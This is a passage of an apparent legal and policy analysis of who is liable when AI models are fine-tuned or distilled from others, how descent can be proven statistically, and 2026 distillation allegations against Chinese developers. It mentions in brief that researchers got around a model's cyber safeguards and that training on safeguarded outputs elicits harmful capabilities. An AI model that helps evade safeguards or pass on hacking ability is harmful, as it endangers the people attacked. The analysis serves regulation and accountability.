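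New York has since dropped the distillation test from its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, reports that the new definition comes almost word for word from the California transparency law that has applied since January 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it used that much compute itself, so a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably has no duties under the Act. New York's accredited universities are also exempt when they do academic research on AI. The attorney general can seek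 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the Act gives victims no right to sue.

### The European Union's two tests

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, broadly the company that develops the model and places it on the European market. The Act does not specify when a company that alters another company's model becomes a provider. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) proposed that this happens when the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale danger posed by the most advanced models). It suggested that using more than a third of the original training compute indicates such a change. The new provider's duties then cover only its own changes, and the first provider keeps its duties for the original model.

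The Commission chose a fraction because the same alteration takes more compute on a bigger model. For many language models, training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Fine-tuning all the weights on d tokens takes about 6 × P × d. The ratio of the second figure to the first is d/D, so the test in effect compares the amount of data in the alteration with the amount in the original training. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need more than 5 trillion to become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will exceed this threshold only in "exceptional circumstances".

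If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a further test in the Commission's consultation paper, under which a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk above that level. They approved of the test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the heavier duties by dividing development among themselves. The final guidelines omit this test. A firm can therefore take a model that used 8 × 10²⁴ operations, add 2.5 × 10²⁴, and pass 10²⁵ without becoming a provider under the one-third test, because it added only 31% of the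 original compute.

The AI Act has different rules for complete AI systems and the models inside them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose changes turn a system into a high-risk one may become its new provider, and that the original provider may have to support them.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be held liable as a manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the level of risk. This definition does not depend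 on the amount of compute.

The original manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, and the modifier has one if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. These defences work fairly well for models with altered weights because, as Hacker and Holweg point out, testers can run an unaltered copy of the base model and see whether it produces the same harmful output.

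The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Alder's liability would therefore depend on whether its release was commercial, as in American product liability law. If Elm builds a commercial product on non-commercial weights, Elm is responsible for defects in the weights too. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so it would help an injured patient but not a hospital that had lost money.

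Hacker and Holweg want the two EU laws to match, so that everyone who becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer. This would be simpler, but combined with the one-third test it would exclude nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model from liability as a manufacturer. They propose a lower bar for becoming a provider, which would avoid that result. The one-third test comes from Commission guidelines that cover only the AI Act, so a court applying the Directive need not adopt it.

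### A student made with 2% of its teacher's compute

Suppose Birch spent $350 million and used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model. Elm then trains a smaller student model on the answers from Birch's model, for $7 million and 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Elm doesn't use Alder's weights and doesn't have Birch's permission. The student nearly matches Birch's model, including at hacking. Assume that Elm has never trained anything larger, and that the resulting attack is serious enough to count under each law.

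| Law | Birch, which developed the teacher | Elm, which developed the student |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (liability) | Probably liable for the whole loss | Not liable under the Act |
| SB 1047 (duties; vetoed) | Duties for its own model; the student is not a derivative | No duties |
| RAISE Act, original text (duties; replaced) | Duties for its own model, including testing whether it could help create another frontier model | No duties, although its student is a frontier model |
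| RAISE Act, as amended (duties) | Duties for its own model | No duties |
| AI Act guidelines (duties) | Duties for its own model | Depends on whether the student is a new model or a modification |
| Product Liability Directive (liability) | Probably not liable | Liable to injured individuals if the student is defective |

The two liability laws lead to opposite results. Under the ARCH Act, the student counts as a frontier model because the bill defines such models by what they can do. Elm does not count as a frontier developer, because the bill applies its compute test to the company. Birch may therefore owe everything under the bill, while Elm, which copied the dangerous ability from Birch, owes nothing. Birch could not use the bill to claim contribution from Elm and would have to rely on other law. If Birch's terms of use required Elm to cover any such liability, the bill would void that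 clause, because it protects everyone except frontier developers from such contracts.

The Future of Life Institute may not have intended this. Its two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes frontier models as trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bill applies that threshold only to developers. If a legislature added the threshold to the definition of a model, the student would fall outside the Act and nobody would be liable under it. A state could fix the bill by making the developer of any frontier model liable, however little compute the developer used.

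Under the Directive, Elm is the manufacturer of the student model whether or not distillation counts as modification. A claim that Birch is liable because its answers were a defective component looks weak, since the Directive's recitals exclude information, such as the contents of a digital file, from the meaning of "product".

New York's original text would have covered the student model because the student cost more than $5 million. If Birch had spent only $200 million, a student costing 2% of that would have cost $4 million and fallen below the threshold. But Elm would have had no duties in either case, because the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. The distillation wording would have covered a large company that distilled a rival's model, but not a small one.

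The result under the AI Act is the least certain. If Birch had distilled its own model, the student would count under the guidelines as a stage in the same model's life, and Birch's duties would continue. The guidelines are unclear on students made by another company. If Elm's student is a new model, Elm is its provider and has the basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The heavier duties would not automatically apply, because the student used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

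If the student is instead a modification of Birch's model, Elm's duties depend on whether it knows or can estimate how much compute Birch used. If it can, the threshold is a third of that compute, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Elm used only 4 × 10²⁴, so it is not a provider and has no duties. If Birch has kept the figure secret and Elm cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Elm exceeds that and takes on all the duties, including the heaviest, because its model is presumed under the guidelines to inherit high-impact capabilities.

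### Where compute thresholds fail

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that a model's abilities grow with the computing power used to train it. This is roughly true when companies train from scratch by similar methods, but it fails for distillation because much of the learning was already done in training the teacher. The guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train a teacher from the student's total. They count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers if those answers are not public, but this adds little to the total. If Birch's model has a trillion weights and Elm collects 10 billion tokens of answers, generating them takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or 0.5% of the compute Elm used for training.

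The guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights that a developer reuses. If Elm builds a model from Alder's weights, the model's compute total can therefore be much higher than if Elm trains an equally capable student on Birch's answers. A company that wants to stay below the threshold could choose distillation for that reason.

Thresholds also miss small changes that make a model more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses modifiers who improve a model's capabilities or damage its safeguards. Neither kind of change necessarily takes much compute. Hacker and Holweg add that fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and that some alterations, such as new instructions or a new source of documents, involve no training.

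Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third line but add a check called consequence scanning. A modifier would have to look for major new risks, and would become a provider if it found any, however little compute it had used. Elm would be a provider under this test because it collected thousands of answers about breaking into networks. The weakness is that the modifier does the scanning and has a reason to find nothing. Hacker and Holweg also suggest presuming that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This would handle the 2% student better, because Elm would have to show that its model was weaker than Birch's.

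Under the AI Act, the Commission can already designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The thresholds may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of them among the Commission's plans for the year.

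Compute is easier to defend as a trigger for duties than for liability. A developer must know whether a duty applies before it releases a model, and often before it trains one. Before training, nobody can measure the model's abilities, but the developer can estimate its compute. A court deciding who pays can examine the finished model and the harm, including what the model could do and where those abilities came from.

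Williams and colleagues recommend placing duties mainly on the original developers, including a duty to reduce the risks from later modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only if modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, because modifiers are numerous and the burden could discourage useful work. That concern is weaker for liability, since a modifier whose model harms nobody owes no damages.

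## Proving that one model descends from another

Elm may deny that its model came from Alder's or Birch's. A model descends from another if its developer made it by altering the other's weights or distilling the other model, and Elm knows whether it did either. The hospitals know much less at first and may only be able to send questions to Elm's model. They must find evidence elsewhere or get a court order for Elm's files.

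The table ranks the evidence roughly from strongest to weakest, though a direct comparison of weights can prove fine-tuning more convincingly than a download log.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | Access needed | Can it show fine-tuning? | Can it show distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release records and licences | The later developer, and the public if it published them | The documents | Yes, if accurate | Yes, if accurate |
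| Access logs | The earlier developer, or the site that hosted the download | Account records, prompts and replies | Shows the download | Shows who received the answers, but not what they did with them |
| Comparison of weights | Each developer, and the public for open weights | Both sets of weights | Yes | No |
| Marks planted in outputs | The earlier developer, which keeps a secret key | The key, and replies from the later model | Not designed for it | Often, if the marking began in time |
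| Similar behaviour | Anyone who can query both models | Replies from both, and sometimes the probabilities behind them | Often | Unreliably |

### Records and logs

A statement from Elm would be strong evidence. Developers often name the model they started from when they release a new one, and a licence may require it. Meta's terms, for example, require products that use its models to carry the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". Elm's internal training records would be even stronger evidence, because they should list the starting weights and the data.

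Records of how a model was trained can be wrong. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a popular research model whose documentation says that its developers removed duplicate documents from the training data. They found overwhelming statistical evidence that the developers had trained it on data that still contained the duplicates.

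If Elm released Alder's file unchanged, a hash would prove it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that any change to the weights changes the hash. A hash therefore cannot identify a fine-tuned copy.

Birch's logs might show that accounts linked to Elm collected thousands of answers about network intrusion. Providers rely mainly on such records to detect distillation, as US developers did in their 2026 allegations. The logs would prove that Elm received the answers, but not that it trained on them. If Elm used false names, someone would also have to connect the accounts to Elm. Birch would want to prove distillation in a dispute with Elm over Birch's terms of use, but the same logs could help make Birch liable in the hospitals' lawsuit.

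### How a statistical test works

If the records are missing or disputed, an expert can test the models. In a statistical test, the expert calculates how surprising the results would be if the two models were unrelated.

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a test that uses the order of a model's training data. Developers usually shuffle their training documents into a random order, and a model memorizes documents from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. A model built on Alder's weights therefore keeps a faint trace of Alder's order. A model trained independently on the same documents has no such trace, because Alder's shuffle did not affect its training.

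The test has four steps:

1. The expert states the null hypothesis, which is that Elm's model is independent of Alder's training run.
2. The expert calculates a test statistic, a single number that should be larger if the null hypothesis is false. Here, the expert takes a large sample of Alder's training documents and measures how probable Elm's model finds the text of each. The statistic is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the documents' positions in Alder's training. It is 0 if there is no relationship, and 1 if Elm's model finds every later document more probable than every earlier one.
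3. The expert calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. One way is to shuffle the positions thousands of times and count how often chance produces so high a correlation. A formula gives the same answer faster.
4. The expert compares the p-value with a threshold chosen in advance, such as 1%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is lower.

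The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many documents. For a small correlation *r* and *n* documents, the p-value depends on *r*√*n*, which is roughly standard normal under the null hypothesis. If *r* is 0.01, 10,000 documents give a value of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is unremarkable. A million documents give a value of 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²³.

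Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models whose training order is public. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The expert can run the test using ordinary queries to Elm's model, but also needs Alder's training data in its original order. A developer facing copyright claims may not want to reveal that data, so the paper suggests disclosing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles.

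The hospitals might have only text that the attack left behind, such as deceptive emails. One version of the test works on text alone but needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but the expert must repeat the last part of Alder's training several times with the data in a different order each time. When the researchers simulated this on a model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

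### False matches when many models are tested

At a 1% threshold, about one unrelated model in 100 will match by chance. Suppose the hospitals do not know where Elm's model came from, and they test it against 200 published models that Elm never used. They should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false matches. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A match therefore means little unless the court knows how many models the expert tested.

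The usual correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the hospitals would need a p-value below 0.01/200 = 0.00005 to declare a match with any one model. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ from the training-order test would be far below this threshold. Many other tests cannot produce p-values that low, because they rank the suspect model against a limited number of comparisons.

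### Comparing weights

Training usually starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights. A fine-tuned model usually keeps most of the original model's pattern of weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. On 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair.

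Thakur and Khoury compare models using what they call centred residual signatures. Trained models of the common "residual" design develop some of the same structure whether or not they are related. The method subtracts that shared structure and compares what remains, giving a score near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. In two experiments on small models, with 52 and 45 pairs, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with three known descendants, which scored 0.996, 0.995 and 0.336. The lowest score was for a version that Meta had trained much further on code. Seven unrelated models of the same design all scored below 0.001.

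The separation is very clear, but seven models are too few to establish a low error rate. If the expert compares a suspect with *n* independent models, the method guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or 12.5% with seven models. The true rate is probably far lower, but this experiment cannot prove it. The score is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether Elm's model came from Alder's, Alder's came from Elm's, or both came from a third. Release dates will often settle the question.

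Thakur and Khoury also tested distilled students, which scored 0.002 on average, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models. A student that starts from fresh weights inherits none of its teacher's weights, and they deliberately count it as unrelated.

Elm started with Alder's weights and then trained them on Birch's answers, so comparing weights would identify Alder but give no sign of Birch. A court that relied only on that comparison would leave Birch out, however much of the hacking ability came from its answers. Alder might then pay the hospitals and be unable to prove its contribution claim against Birch.

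### Marks planted in outputs

Birch can make distillation easier to prove by marking its model's answers in advance. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to split the vocabulary into two random halves before each token, and call one half "green". The teacher model slightly favours green tokens, especially those a student model is likely to pick up. A student trained on the answers learns to slightly favour green tokens too.

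The null hypothesis is that the student's choices are independent of the key, in which case about half its tokens should be green. If a fraction *g* of *n* sampled tokens is green, and *g* is above one half, the p-value is at most exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²). If 52% are green, this bound is 0.45 with 1,000 tokens, which is no evidence, but about 0.0003 with 10,000.

The hardest experiment assumed that the tester could only query the student and did not know its design. The test detected 55% of 100 distilled students, compared with 24% for an older marking method. It wrongly flagged none of 100 students trained on unmarked answers, which is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The marks also made the teacher worse. It solved about 80% of a set of school maths problems with a light mark and 67% with the stronger mark used in this experiment.

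In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) describe a test that would be easier to explain to a jury. It checks whether a student's answers fit the teacher's real watermark key better than they fit 999 unused decoy keys. If the student is unrelated to the teacher, each of the 1,000 keys is equally likely to fit best, so the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance. They trained 1,200 students for each watermark setting. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the test detected 79% of the students in the easiest setting and 45% in the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the previous method. To reach the 0.00005 threshold for screening 200 models, the expert would need 19,999 decoys.

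A negative result does not clear Birch. Student models that had learned maths from the teacher showed the mark in answers about maths, but hardly at all in code or conversation. An expert should therefore question Elm's model about network security. Even on maths, the test did no better than chance when marked answers made up a tenth or less of the training data.

Watermarks also cannot help trace answers that Birch sold before it began marking them. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, so models trained on the output of its older ones may carry no mark. Birch holds the detection key, so the hospitals may need a court order to run the test.

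### Similar behaviour

Two models can behave alike because their developers used the same public data. To measure this effect, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens. The score for a pair of models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the sentences. Models with no documented relationship scored 0.22 on average, and fine-tuned models scored 0.39 with the models they came from. But models with the same training data and no shared weights scored 0.48. By this measure, models from two independent companies could look more closely related than Elm and Alder.

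*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by looking for shared mistakes. As in an exam, identical odd mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than identical right answers. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the earlier model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model does not usually give. The suspect model then answers the same questions with the options in four different orders. In one illustration, a true descendant agreed with the earlier model on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model agreed on 10.

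Stemma was tested on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related ones. In a second experiment with 1,260 pairs, which varied the suspect models' instructions and settings, it detected 93.5%. An expert using Stemma needs the earlier model's token probabilities but only ordinary replies from the suspect model.

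We can learn little about distillation from these figures. Some of the 56 models were distilled from a teacher, but Zhang and colleagues count each of those as a relative of the model whose weights it started from, not of its teacher. A match would again be evidence against Alder rather than Birch.

Wu and colleagues queried DeepSeek-V3 through its online service and compared its replies with those of 13 other models. Four of these had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had built from V3. The distilled models gave the same first token as V3 on 77% to 85% of the prompts, while two of the other models did so on 86%. TokenPrint did not separate the distilled group from the rest (p = 0.13, n = 13). Labelling four of the 13 models "distilled" at random would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time.

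Four students are too few to show that distillation leaves no trace. One student agreed with V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the model it started from. We would expect such an increase if distillation had moved the student towards the teacher, but this is only one pair of models.

Detection is more accurate with more access to the models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a student with an earlier version of the same model and looks for the teacher whose answers became more probable between the two versions. The method named the right teacher for all 19 students trained for the study and for all seven public ones. However, it needs token probabilities and a suitable earlier version. For the public students, it also needed the teacher's written reasoning, and it identified none of their teachers correctly from the final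 answers alone.

Picking the teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the teacher is on the list. When the researchers removed the true teacher and used a threshold set without any of that teacher's students, the method wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases. The method also identified the teacher of a student that had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers. A match may therefore prove that Elm used Birch's answers without showing that they made much difference.

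*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) sets its detection threshold by training distilled and independent models for comparison. Chen and Du detected every distilled suspect model at a 2% significance level, but they used only one teacher and one student design.

### Whether the results meet the civil standard

In most US civil cases, the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not. After a match, the probability of descent depends on the test's error rate, how often the test detects true descendants, and how plausible descent was beforehand. A match from a test with a 1% error rate therefore does not make descent 99% certain.

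If Elm started from one of 201 published models and no other evidence suggests which, Stemma's figures imply that the hospitals can expect about 0.88 true matches and 2 false ones from testing all 201. The chance that a given match is correct is then 0.88/2.88, or about 31%, which is not enough. But if download records already make it 50% likely that Elm used Alder's model, a match with that model raises the probability to 0.878/(0.878 + 0.01), or about 99%. With these error rates, a match is enough whenever the chance of descent based on the other evidence is above about 1 in 90.

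The civil standard of proof is low enough that even a poor test can meet it. Rawat and colleagues' method detected 13 of 19 true cases at the threshold that produced 5 false accusations in 19. If the chance of descent were even before the test, a match would raise it to 13/18, or 72%. I would not want a verdict to rest on that, because the figures come from so few students and only three teachers.

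A failed test is only weak evidence against descent. At the 55% detection rate in the hardest experiment on planted marks, finding no mark would lower a 50% probability of descent only to about 31%.

US federal judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. The published rates mostly come from small open models, and the rate for a system like Elm's could differ. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for attribution, and Thakur and Khoury describe their score as "not a legal determination".

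The hospitals' best case against Birch would combine different kinds of evidence, such as logs showing that Elm collected the answers and a planted mark that appears when Elm's model discusses network security. Two tests of similar behaviour would add less, because shared training data could produce a false match in both.

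## Estimating what distillation added to a later model

Suppose the hospitals have proved that Elm trained its model on Birch's answers. This doesn't show how much those answers added to the model's ability to break into networks. The model may have learned to do so from them, or it may already have been able to and become only slightly better at it.

A teacher model's contribution is the difference between what the student model can do and what it could have done without the teacher's data. The public allegations of distillation in 2026 mostly concern how much data developers took, which is easier to measure than that difference.

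### The allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from its Claude models and train their own models on them. It counted more than 16 million prompt-and-reply exchanges. DeepSeek accounted for at least 150,000, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and MiniMax for 13 million. When TechInformed covered the allegations in February, none of the three companies had responded publicly.

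Anthropic published newer and mostly much larger figures in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the numbers below are minimums.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
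| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | None |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They conclude that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy.

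The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of their effect, because a company can collect an enormous amount of data that barely improves its model. The skills they list for DeepSeek include legal work, creative writing and answering questions, and for Moonshot they include software engineering and mathematics. Neither list mentions hacking, so a court could accept every accusation and still know little about whether these teacher models made a student model better at breaking into hospitals' systems.

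### Dates and multiple teachers

The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the 12, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

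The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names. Some versions of V3 came out late enough to have been distilled from the newer teacher models. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were released after the agencies' own mid-2025 cut-off.

These errors could change who pays. If the original R1 had caused a disaster and a court divided the teachers' part of the loss equally among the 12 listed models, Anthropic would bear a third of that part, although none of its four models on the list existed when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI would bear only five-twelfths, although it had made every listed teacher that was available in time. A court should therefore identify the exact version that caused the harm and exclude any data that its developer collected too late to use.

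The 18-entry list for Moonshot has different problems. Two of the entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", are names for the same Google model. Another, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs may not have broken any rule.

Even an accurate list of teachers would not show how much each one mattered. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of distillation that month, in a memo to US lawmakers (*3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, 2026). If DeepSeek's model learned much the same things from Claude and ChatGPT, removing only one would make little difference, because the model could have learned them from the other, though removing both might make a large difference.

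Teacher models can also serve different purposes. Anthropic alleges that before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from another US developer's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The grading would have been impossible without the solutions, which might have been of little use ungraded. Each teacher could therefore appear responsible for most of the improvement, and their estimated contributions would add up to more than the total.

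Anthropic says Zhipu first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of Fable's stricter cyber safeguards. If so, Fable probably contributed little to GLM's hacking ability, however many exchanges Zhipu had with it.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. Within about a week, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused the company of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5. Kratsios had made a more general accusation against Chinese companies in an April memo, which Axios described in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

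According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record.

The dates make it very unlikely that Fable's answers were used in K3's pre-training, but they could have been used in a final round of fine-tuning, which can take days. Some people may also have been able to use Fable before 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had temporarily put export controls on Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. A court would need to know exactly who had access and when.

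The three agencies repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3. Anthropic's report from that month offers little support for this claim. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its more powerful relatives, and it names only Zhipu as targeting Fable. The Moonshot traffic it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has helped build open models, wrote in the Interconnects essay *Kimi K3* that any distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot says changes in K3's design, training and data made it roughly 2.5 times as efficient as its previous model. In *On Kimi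 K3*, thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled" and probably about six months behind the best closed models.

K3 also shows why a court should not judge a dangerous ability by general test scores. The Decoder reported that K3 scored close to Fable on popular benchmarks, but a British institute found its cyber abilities far behind the frontier. The Decoder suggests this unevenness could be a sign of distillation. It could equally mean that Moonshot put less effort into cybersecurity, so it is not strong evidence for either side.

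### Whether distillation is the core

Lambert answered Anthropic's February allegations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers for fine-tuning. He still didn't consider distillation crucial to what these companies' models could do.

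Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to learn from its own attempts at this stage, so copying a teacher's answers does not help. Those answers mostly serve beforehand as a "cold start", which makes the model good enough for some of its early attempts to succeed.

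Developers can also do without a cold start. Millidge points out that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, which worked, though less efficiently. He thinks that if Chinese developers lost access to US models, they could pay local experts to write out solutions, as US developers already do.

These arguments make "core" look like an exaggeration, but they don't cover everything Anthropic alleges. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers, and Alibaba of using Claude to help build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Millidge lists unreliable grading and a lack of varied environments among the real bottlenecks. A teacher model could therefore contribute to the stage he considers most important without the student copying any of its answers. But Lambert thinks DeepSeek is very unlikely to have used Claude's grades during live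 reinforcement learning, given how widely DeepSeek had spread its access.

Each of these parties has some stake in the question. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on chips, and Millidge says that Zyphra distils other models too.

### Evidence on the size of the effect

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that distillation might let a developer get close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It described the evidence as patchy.

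Some of that evidence comes from models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. Distillation appeared to contribute much more to their maths ability than to their science ability. Matching their scores without it appeared to require several times the pre-training compute on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and a hundred times or more on MATH, a set of maths problems.

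The choice of test matters even within mathematics. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on MATH, compared with 97.3% for R1. On the harder AIME competition problems, it scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1. The student seems to have acquired most of R1's mathematical skill if judged by MATH, but much less if judged by AIME. Neither score shows how much R1 added, because that depends on what the student could do before distillation.

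Epoch AI also considered Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's effect.

Controlled studies avoid this difficulty by changing one thing at a time. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a distilled model with its base model and with models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model reasoned better than all of them, although it had learned from fewer than 920 examples. This is some evidence that a cold start is more than a minor convenience, at least for a model that has not yet learned to reason well.

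In the closest published test on a dangerous ability, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that training on a frontier model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier one. Anthropic reports, based on its own research, that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task, but gives no figures.

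If Anthropic is right, a court cannot consider only the answers about network intrusion in Elm's training data, because Birch's help with ordinary programming might also have made Elm's model better at hacking.

### Why the number of exchanges is a poor measure

A court could not reliably measure contribution by the number of exchanges Elm had with Birch's model, which Birch's logs would show, because exchanges vary in length. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges with Claude, while Lambert's assumptions imply 130 to 325 billion.

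The length of the counting period also matters. Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba is more than 12 times its figure for DeepSeek, but Anthropic counted Alibaba's exchanges over about three months and DeepSeek's over two weeks. Alibaba's daily average was therefore only about twice as high.

Many exchanges also had purposes other than teaching a student model new skills. Most of those that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu cleaned up data that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba used Claude for some of its own engineering work. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic claims only that Moonshot saved at least some of the results.

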